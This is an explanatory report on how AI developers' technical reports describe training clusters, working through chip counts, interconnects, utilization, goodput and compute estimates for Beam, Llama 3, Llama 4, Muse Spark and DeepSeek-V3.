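# What frontier model reports disclose about their training clusters

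## What figures describe a training cluster, and what does each one reveal?

A training cluster is the set of machines a developer uses to train one large AI model. It consists of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors), the servers that hold them, a network and storage. Training the largest language models takes thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of accelerators working on the same job for weeks. Some developers publish how many chips they used, how they connected them, and how well and how long they ran, while others publish almost none of this.

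When developers disclose these figures, they mostly do so in a technical report, which is their own paper on how they built a model and how it performs. A model card or system card accompanies a release and deals mainly with uses, test results and safety, with little or no engineering. The two can overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, devotes about forty pages to safety and also gives nearly every hardware figure an outsider could want for Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Beam is therefore the real example here, alongside an invented one.

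A cluster is the set of machines that work on the same training run, even if they are in different places. Google trained the largest model in its *Gemini* (2023) report across several data centers at once. By contrast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts only systems on a single contiguous campus, which makes sense for a census of buildings.

### Why the chips exchange data at every step

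A language model consists of a very large number of numerical parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. In each step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, or fragment of a word. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradients, which show how each parameter should change. The next step starts from the updated parameters, so no chip can run far ahead of the others.

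A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would be far too slow to train it. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) describes the usual ways of dividing the work, each of which requires different communication between chips. In data parallelism, many copies of the model process different parts of the batch, and the chips add up their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so each chip holds only a partial sum until it combines its result with its neighbors'. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, which pass intermediate results to one another and sit idle when the next batch of work is late. Large training runs combine all three methods.

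*MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) gives the time for N chips to sum M bytes over links of bandwidth B as about 2(N−1)/N × M/B, plus a delay that grows with every chip added. The gradients of a 200-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Summing them over links of 50 gigabytes per second would take about 16 seconds at every training step. Engineers avoid this wait by splitting the model first, so that each chip exchanges only its own share, and by sending data while the chips calculate.

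When Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a simple sharded form of data parallelism, throughput per GPU fell by 37 percent between 128 and 2,048 GPUs because the chips spent more time waiting. Power per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts.

### The facts a report can give

| Fact | What an outsider learns from it |
|---|---|
| Chip type | Each chip's peak speed, memory and power draw, from the manufacturer's datasheet |
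| Chip count | The size of the machine and, with the chip type, roughly what it cost |
| Interconnect (the links between accelerators) | How fast the chips can share results, and so how far the design can grow before they wait on one another |
| Number format | Which of the several peak speeds on the datasheet applies |
| Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) | How much of the peak speed went into arithmetic the model requires |
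| Goodput | How much of the run advanced training, once failures and restarts are taken off |
| Duration | How long the developer tied up the machine |
| GPU-hours (GPUs × hours) | The rental bill at a given price, but the computation only if the chip type is known |
| Energy | The electricity bill, and a rough check on the number of chips |
| Location | The power grid and the legal jurisdiction behind the run |

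A chip count can understate the hardware a training run occupies. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, but it used only 64 of the 72 in each rack and kept the others as spares or for less important jobs, so the run occupied 96 racks holding 6,912 GPUs. Nvidia's NVLink gives each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within a rack, counting both directions, while an Ethernet-based network gives it 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between racks. Because of that gap, Reflection kept the parts of the model that exchange the most data inside single racks.

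It is easy to misstate a GPU's peak speed by a factor of two or four by using the figure for the wrong number format. Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), while FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of work. For the server version of its H100 GPU, NVIDIA (2024) lists 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 4,000 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. According to a footnote, both speeds are halved for ordinary calculations, which don't use a shortcut called sparsity. The ordinary BF16 peak is therefore about 10^15 FLOP/s, and using the headline FP8 figure for a BF16 run overstates it fourfold.

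No real run reaches the peak, and MFU measures the shortfall:

MFU = tokens processed per second × FLOP the model requires per token ÷ peak FLOP/s of all the chips

MFU counts only the computation that the model requires. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, a 2021 paper on Nvidia's training software, says this takes one extra forward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work, so chips can be busier than their MFU suggests.

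Sources also differ in which peak they use to calculate MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the run's number format, whereas *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the BF16 peak, which makes an FP8 run look twice as efficient as it would against the FP8 peak. MFU values vary widely in any case. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.5 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model in tests on at most 256 GPUs. Reflection reports 21 percent for Beam's pretraining in steady running and 18 percent averaged over all executed steps.

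The Gemini report defines goodput, which covers what MFU leaves out, as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the job's elapsed time. Failures become routine at scale because, in Janapa Reddi's simple model, the average time between them is inversely proportional to the number of servers. If each server fails once every five years, a cluster of 1,250 servers, enough for 10,000 GPUs at eight per server, has a failure about every day and a half. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and went through 103 recoveries, and its goodput was 77 percent. After each restart, the GPUs also took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their normal MFU, a loss that Reflection counts under MFU rather than goodput.

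### Two routes to training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Outsiders can calculate it from the hardware or from the model.

The hardware route is a single multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × MFU

A hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 50 days (4.32 million seconds). Its MFU averages 40 percent over the whole period, including interruptions. Multiplying these four figures gives about 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

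The other route ignores the hardware:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer, and this brings the total to about 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate for models trained on short passages of text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 14.4 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 200 billion × 14.4 trillion, which is again about 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two descriptions fit the same run.

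The factor of 6 leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the extra compute for each token as 6 × text length × layer width × number of layers. If the invented model has 65 layers of width 16,000, attention adds about 4 percent more compute with passages of 8,000 tokens and about 67 percent more with passages of 128,000. The omission therefore matters for long-context training but not for most pretraining.

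Mixture-of-experts models need one more correction. They contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula therefore uses only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 21.

Beam also allows a test of both routes on a real run. The model route gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the other route, Reflection calculates MFU against a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, so 6,144 GPUs at 18 percent for 21.9 days give 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 41 percent more than the model route. This result is too high because the 18 percent covers only the steps the cluster executed, including some it later had to repeat, and excludes the time it was idle. Multiplying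 by the 77 percent goodput lowers it to 3.6 × 10^24. Most of the remaining gap disappears if the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes are left out, which reduces the run to 20.2 days, although Reflection's goodput table applies the 77 percent to the full 21.9. Published figures are unlikely to bring the two routes much closer, and getting this close required checking what each percentage covered.

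Some missing figures limit a compute estimate more than others. The model route needs both of its numbers, and for a mixture-of-experts model the parameter count must be the active one, not the total. On the hardware route, GPU-hours can replace chip count and duration, but they are of little use without the chip type. If the number format is unknown, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two. MFU is usually unknown. When Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models, studied what drives the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

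When a developer withholds MFU, analysts assume a typical value. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for that database, gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs, and an accuracy of within a factor of three for estimates that rest on this assumption alone. For the invented run, the assumption gives a tolerable range of 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Beam, it would have given 2.3 to 3.9 times the true figure. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from the model rather than the hardware when it can. If a developer discloses enough to calculate both the training compute and the cluster's theoretical maximum, an outsider can divide the first by the second to recover MFU.

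Neither formula includes interconnect, energy or location, but energy can help check a claim about chip count. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. By this method, 10,000 chips rated at 700 watts would draw up to 13.8 megawatts and use up to 16.5 gigawatt-hours over 50 days. But an electricity bill is poor evidence of how much useful arithmetic a cluster did, because chips also draw power while waiting, as in the experiment by Fernandez and colleagues.

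### The final run and the work before it

All of these calculations describe the final training run, which produced the released model. Before that run, developers also use compute on smaller experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 percent over slightly later periods. These estimates have wide margins of error. They are also shares of spending, not of FLOP, and the two can differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, even a complete description of the final run would leave out most of the R&D compute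 spending at all three companies.

The compute used in a model's final training run and the total used to develop it can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

The final training run now has several stages, and a reported figure may cover only the first, pretraining. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reflection then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. This stage used roughly 10,500 GPUs, or about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. But most of those GPUs were generating attempts rather than updating the model, and generation makes poor use of a chip's peak speed, so reinforcement learning need not have used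 twice as many FLOP as pretraining. Estimating compute as six times parameters times pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

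## What has Meta published about the clusters behind Llama 3 and its later models?

Meta's fullest account of a training cluster is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of open-weight models. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Since then, the company has published less about how it trained each new model, but its engineers have written detailed papers about much larger clusters. Those papers don't make clear which models, if any, the largest runs produced.

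### The Llama 3 cluster

Meta pretrained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a rated power of 700 watts. These GPUs were part of a cluster of 24,576 in one data center building. Each server in the cluster holds eight GPUs connected by NVLink, and each rack holds two servers. A pod consists of 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, and the cluster has eight pods.

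Servers communicate over Ethernet at 400 gigabits per second, using a protocol (RoCE) that writes data directly into another machine's memory. Within a pod, all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. Between pods, the network has an oversubscription ratio of 1:7, so if every GPU in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 57 of its 400 gigabits per second. A job of 16,384 GPUs needs at least six pods, so some of its traffic has to cross these oversubscribed links.

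Training traffic also comes in a few very large flows, and ordinary routing can send several of them down the same path. Meta split the traffic between any two GPUs into 16 smaller flows, spread them over different paths, and used switches with large buffers to absorb bursts. With these changes, Meta ran the 24,000-GPU cluster without the usual congestion-control methods.

The storage system has 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers and can sustain 2 terabytes per second, with a peak of 7. Its hardest job is saving checkpoints, the copies of the training state that a run restarts from after a failure. Each GPU saves up to 4 gigabytes, so a full checkpoint is at most about 65 terabytes, which would take 33 seconds to write at the sustained rate and 9 at the peak. Meta wanted to keep the pauses for saving short so that it could save more often and lose less work at each restart.

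### How Meta divided the work

Meta combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism with a fourth method, context parallelism, which divides a long passage of text among several GPUs. Tokens late in a passage take more computation because they attend to more earlier tokens. To even out the work, Meta cut each passage into twice as many chunks as there were GPUs sharing it and gave each GPU two, pairing the first chunk with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on.

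Meta arranged the parallelism to suit the network. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so Meta kept each tensor-parallel group to the eight GPUs in one server. Data parallelism tolerates delay best, because GPUs can fetch the parameters they will need next while they are still calculating, so it can span pods. In the main configuration, 128 GPUs (8 × 16) worked through one share of the batch, and 128 such groups ran in parallel. The layout probably also affected the model's design. Meta removed one layer each from the first and last pipeline stages, which have extra work to do, and this would explain why the model has 126 layers and not 128.

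*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the following speeds, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s):

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Passage length (tokens) | Tokens per batch | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 16M | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 16M | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 16M | 380 | 38% |

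Doubling the number of GPUs raised total throughput by about 86 percent. Meta attributes the shortfall from a full doubling to the fixed batch size, which left each data-parallel group with 16 passages per step instead of 32. Some GPUs in a pipeline are idle while the first pieces of a batch move to the last stage and while the last pieces finish. The ratio of idle time to working time is (P − 1)/(V × M), where P is the number of GPUs along the pipeline, V is the number of stages each one holds and M is the number of pieces. Fewer passages mean fewer pieces, which raises this ratio.

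### Fifty-four days of failures

Meta also published a log of interruptions covering 54 days of pretraining. The job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data, and 419 were unexpected, or one about every three hours. The causes of the unexpected ones were:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share as printed | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
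| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.3% | 7.2% |

The printed share for faulty GPUs is wrong. They caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3 percent. The counts add up to 419, but the printed percentages add up to only 94.9. The mistake also affects the text, where Meta attributes 58.7 percent of unexpected interruptions to GPUs, which is the sum of the printed shares. Calculated from the counts, the share is 268 out of 419, or 64 percent. Meta's other summary figure, that about 78 percent involved confirmed or suspected hardware problems, fits the counts if it includes seven unexplained communication timeouts.

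Despite all this, Meta reports an effective training time, also called goodput, above 90 percent. Beam's was 77 percent on fewer than half as many GPUs. If Meta's figure holds for the 54 days of the log, the average interruption took less than 17 minutes of training time. Software handled nearly all of the recoveries, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Meta also reported that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. When all the GPUs paused together, for instance to wait for a checkpoint, the data center's power draw could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. By Epoch AI's method, 16,384 of these GPUs draw up to about 23 megawatts with their servers and cooling, so a swing of that size is most of the job's power use.

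### Why the GPU-hours imply a lower speed

Estimating training compute from the model's size and training data gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta states. Meta's model card for this version (Llama 3.1) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Dividing the compute by that figure gives 341 TFLOP/s per GPU, about 34 percent of the H100's peak, but all three configurations in Meta's table are faster.

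Downtime probably accounts for much of the difference. The speeds in the table seem to have been measured while the job was running steadily, whereas GPU-hours normally include time spent restarting. At 90 percent effective training time, a speed of 400 TFLOP/s averages 360 TFLOP/s overall.

The compute total is also a little low because it leaves out attention. With 126 layers of width 16,384, attention adds about 4 percent to the compute for passages of 8,192 tokens and 67 percent for passages of 131,072. Meta used roughly 800 billion tokens to extend the passage length in six stages. If all those tokens had come in passages of 131,072, attention would add about 7 percent to the whole run's compute and raise the average from 341 to 367 TFLOP/s. The true addition is smaller, since most stages used shorter passages and Meta blocked attention between separate documents. Still, downtime and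 attention together could account for most of the gap, perhaps all of it.

The early part of the run may have been slower as well. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, soon moved to 8 million, and used 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens. All three rows of the table describe 16-million-token batches, so none of them covers the first 18 percent of the training data, when smaller batches left each group with less work to fill its pipeline. Meta could have avoided the loss by starting on fewer GPUs, but it does not say how many it used then. It is also unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion long-passage tokens. If they don't, the run needed about 5 percent more compute than the stated total, without counting the extra compute for attention, and the apparent gap shrinks further.

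So the published figures may all be correct. But multiplying the GPU-hours by the 41 percent in the table would overstate the compute by about a fifth. The lower figure is the one to use with GPU-hours, and we know it only because Meta disclosed enough to calculate it.

On 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take about 78 days, or longer if part of the run used only 8,192. The failure log therefore covers at most about 69 percent of the run.

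Even this account has gaps. In the infrastructure section, Meta doesn't give the site, total duration, GPU-hours or electricity use. It also doesn't say how many tokens it processed in each configuration. For the small experiments that guided the choice of model size, it gives a compute range of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, but no total. For the six rounds of fine-tuning after pretraining, it gives learning rates and step counts, but doesn't identify the hardware.

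### Llama 4: a launch post and a model card

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a technical report. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is a survey that outsiders later compiled from Meta's public material. The two released models, Scout and Maverick, are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters each. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that it was still training and was using to teach the smaller models.

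*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's launch post, describes a training job only in half a sentence about Behemoth. Meta pretrained the model in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and reached 390 TFLOP/s per GPU. The post presents this as high utilization, but that depends on which peak is used. If the GPUs were H100s, 390 TFLOP/s is about 39 percent of the BF16 peak but only about 20 percent of the FP8 peak. It is also lower than the throughput of Llama 3's main configuration, even though Behemoth used the faster format. FP8 may still have helped, since a mixture-of-experts model needs more communication for the same arithmetic, but the post has no network details or breakdown that would let a reader check.

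The model card has the GPU-hours. According to the copy in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, pretraining took 5.0 million H100 hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index in which Meta's score has since fallen, lists about 40 trillion and 22 trillion training tokens for the two models. These figures are enough for a rough reconciliation:

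| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | 227 (calculated) |
| Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | 262 (calculated) |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | over 30 trillion, if it saw the whole data mix | not disclosed | at least 5.2 × 10^25 on that assumption | 390 (from Meta) |

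Scout and Maverick come out well below Behemoth's speed. Downtime and attention must again explain some of the gap, and attention could matter a great deal for Scout, which Meta trained on passages of up to 256,000 tokens. Meta has not published a list of configurations like the one for Llama 3, so there is no way to separate these effects from plain inefficiency.

The missing GPU-hours for Behemoth matter more, because Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Behemoth's training was therefore an input to a model that anyone can download. At 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 37 million GPU-hours, or 47 days on 32,768 GPUs. That is five times the 7.38 million hours on the model card for the two released models together, and more than Meta used for Llama 3's largest model. By this estimate, the card's total leaves out most of the compute used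 to produce Llama 4.

The card also lists greenhouse gas emissions of 1,354 tons for Scout and 645 tons for Maverick. Dividing each figure by the product of the model's GPU-hours and 700 watts gives 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in both cases, so Meta apparently applied one conversion factor to the hours. The emissions figures don't identify the site or give the metered electricity use. The copy of the card in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* describes the machines only as "Meta's custom built GPU clusters".

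### The papers on larger clusters

Six months later, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gave more detail about the hardware. The paper describes NCCLX, the software library Meta's GPUs use to exchange data in training. It explains that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs usually needs several buildings, and that Meta built a network to join nearby ones into a single system. Meta also reduced the oversubscription between zones of a building from Llama 3's 1:7 to 1:2.8, which raises each GPU's worst-case share of a 400-gigabit link from 57 to about 143 gigabits. The same 1:2.8 ratio applies between buildings, but a message to another building still takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack.

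The paper leaves unclear whether Meta trained a Llama 4 model on 64,000 GPUs, twice the number in the launch post. It reports that NCCLX shortened each Llama 4 training step by up to 12 percent, and one table shows how much GPU memory the software saved in "Llama4 pre-training on 64K GPUs". But in the text, Si and colleagues describe the same memory measurements as coming from "llama4-like pre-training runs", and they don't name Scout, Maverick or Behemoth there. On 65,536 GPUs, all the GPU-hours on the model card would have taken less than five days. The 64,000-GPU job could have been a later stage of Behemoth, a test or a model that Meta never released. Elsewhere the paper mentions production runs on up to 100,000 GPUs without naming the models.

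*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of a Meta cluster of that size. It addresses the problem that in ordinary training a single failure stops every GPU. This was tolerable at Llama 3's scale, but with 98,000 GPUs, reconnecting them alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000, and a full recovery takes up to 10 minutes.

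The solution is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training on their share of the data. The restarted group copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest train the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, so all the groups have the same parameters after the update.

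Meta tested this on 12 groups of 8,192 H100s, or 98,304 GPUs, in four buildings. Each group trained a dense model with several trillion parameters at about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues don't give the number format, so this could be about 45 percent of the GPU's peak speed if they used BF16, or about half that percentage if they used FP8. Either way, about ten days of uninterrupted running on the cluster would match the computation used to train Llama 3's largest model.

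The team could run only one short test at full scale, in which it deliberately stopped one group and brought it back. To check that the method does not harm the finished model, it trained much smaller models on 256 GPUs and found no lasting difference. That is reasonable evidence about accuracy, but it does not show that a 98,000-GPU run would keep running for weeks.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate the paper's main result, a rise in effective training time from 44 to 80 percent, by assuming a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes are left for training, or 44 percent. With the new method, the whole cluster stops for 3 minutes and runs on 11 of its 12 groups for the other 7, which gives (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80 percent.

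Both assumptions are doubtful. In the test, the cluster lost about 3 minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined, nearly 5 minutes in all. Two corrections reduce the total to about 3 minutes, but the team had not yet retested them at full scale. With the stalls as measured, the new method would be about 72 percent effective. The assumed failure rate, however, may be too pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that a job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If failures rise in proportion to the number of servers, 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 50 minutes, whereas the same calculation from Llama 3's log gives one every 30 minutes. At one failure every 50 minutes, ordinary training would be 80 percent effective and the new method about 93 percent. The paper does not reconcile the two rates, but the newest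 and largest system may well have been less reliable than the 32,000-GPU one.

The smaller job ran long enough to produce a failure table that can be compared with Llama 3's. It had 678 unexpected interruptions, and 95 to 97 percent of its time was effective. GPU memory caused the most interruptions, at 22.9 percent, while faulty GPU computation, the leading cause in Llama 3's log, fell to 7.4 percent. Numerical errors caused only 37 interruptions, all traceable to seven servers, but some took days to investigate. If the interruption rate and the table cover the same events, the job ran for about 72 days.

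Salpekar and colleagues do not name the model in this job. They mention that it had 2 trillion parameters and several experts, which matches Behemoth, as does the number of GPUs, so the identification is plausible but still an inference. They also do not say that any released model was trained on the 98,000-GPU cluster. Their introduction cites the Llama 4 launch post and two outside articles in a sentence about training on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, but the post mentions only 32,000. The paper is good evidence that Meta could connect and operate a cluster of this size in early 2026, but it does not show which models, if any, Meta finished training there.

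### Muse Spark

Two months after that paper, Meta released Muse Spark, its first frontier model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), doesn't give the chip type, chip count, training duration or total compute. It mentions the Hyperion data center as one of Meta's investments in future scaling, but doesn't connect it to Muse Spark's training.

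The post's one claim about training compute is that Meta can now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To estimate this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating compute to performance, and compared how much compute the old and new methods would need to reach the same level. By the estimate above, Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the new method should match it with less than 2.2 × 10^23. Muse Spark is more capable than Maverick, and the comparison doesn't show how much compute Meta used to train it. The total could be less than Maverick's or many times more.

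Meta plots performance against reinforcement learning compute, but measures that compute in training steps. A step has no fixed number of FLOP, so the curve shows that more training helped, but not how much compute Meta used. *Life After Llama*, an article on the release, also lists the parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Without the number of active parameters, tokens or GPU-hours, an outsider cannot do either of the two calculations that work for Llama 3.

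## What did DeepSeek report for V3, and what is missing for V4?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model. For V4, which followed 16 months later, outsiders can estimate it only from the model. DeepSeek explains at length how it designed and trained V4, but it doesn't disclose which chips it used, how many, or for how long.

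The main account of V3 is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. It then extended the text length the model can handle to 128,000 tokens and finished with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last column below shows how long each stage would take on the whole cluster:

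| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Time on 2,048 GPUs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54.2 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 56.7 days |

### A cluster with weaker links

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper on the hardware, describes the changes. Nvidia reduced the NVLink bandwidth between GPUs in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That leaves 200 each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed in a 64-bit number format, but V3's training relied on much shorter formats.

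Each server holds eight GPUs, each with its own network card. The cards use InfiniBand, a networking technology, and each carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Zhao and colleagues assume about 40 gigabytes per second in practice, so a GPU could send data about four times as fast within its server as to another server.

DeepSeek divided the network between servers into eight separate planes. The first GPU in every server connects to the first plane, the second to the second, and so on. With two layers of 64-port switches, each plane can serve 2,048 GPUs, so all eight can serve 16,384. Traffic between planes must first move from one GPU or card to another inside a server. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network costs $4,390 per connected GPU, against $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. V3 trained at almost the same speed on this network as on a single-plane alternative,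 at 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens per day respectively.

DeepSeek connected only "just over two thousand" GPUs to this network, an eighth of its capacity, and the paper attributes this to policy and regulatory constraints. The number covers one cluster and doesn't show how many GPUs DeepSeek had in total, which matters for the later argument about what V3 cost.

### Hiding communication behind computation

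Mixture-of-experts models put an unusually heavy load on a network. In most of V3's layers, the model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and also to one shared expert that handles every token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so at each of these layers a GPU has to send a token's internal representation, about 7,000 numbers, to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek found that this traffic took about as long as the computation, so the GPUs would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for it.

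DeepSeek's first response was to avoid tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. Meta could use it for Llama 3 because its H100 servers had full NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek instead saved enough memory elsewhere to do without it, partly by recalculating some intermediate results. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, with 128 GPUs per stage.

DeepSeek also restricted the model itself so that each token's eight experts were on at most four servers. The sending GPU transmits the token once to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and the GPU that receives it there forwards it over NVLink. Without the limit, a token could need eight InfiniBand transfers, one for each expert's server. NVLink has about 3.2 times the bandwidth of InfiniBand, so a server can forward a token to about three experts in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver it. DeepSeek estimated that it could have used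 up to 13 experts per token with the same communication time.

The remaining traffic had to run during computation, so DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds pieces of the batch into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU can then pair a piece on its forward pass with another on its backward pass, calculating for one while it sends or receives data for the other. To help calculation and communication overlap, DeepSeek split the work on each piece into attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' calculations, and returning the results.

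This approach requires every GPU to hold two copies of its share of the parameters, and up to 20 of each GPU's processing units handle communication instead of arithmetic. The pipeline is also still idle for about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step in measurements by Zhao and colleagues.

### Why one run has several utilization figures

V3's estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per GPU. The same calculation for Llama 3's largest model gives 341. V3 used less than a tenth of that model's GPU-hours, but it also needed less than a tenth of the compute, because each token passes through 37 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. The reduction in GPU-hours therefore came almost entirely from the model's design. DeepSeek's engineering mattered because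 it let a model that needs much more communication between GPUs run at about the same speed on weaker links.

Zhao and colleagues report higher speeds, 385 and 432 TFLOP/s, which differ from the 343 only because they count different operations. At 272.8 billion tokens per day, each GPU processes about 1,542 tokens per second. Six times the active parameters is 222 billion FLOP per token, which gives the 343 figure. The paper counts 250 billion because it includes attention over passages of 4,096 tokens, which gives 385. The 432 figure counts the whole attention matrix, including the half that would relate each token to later ones. This kind of language model doesn't use that half, but some training software counts it anyway.

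| Operations counted | FLOP per token | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With the whole attention matrix | about 280 billion | 432 | 44% | 22% |

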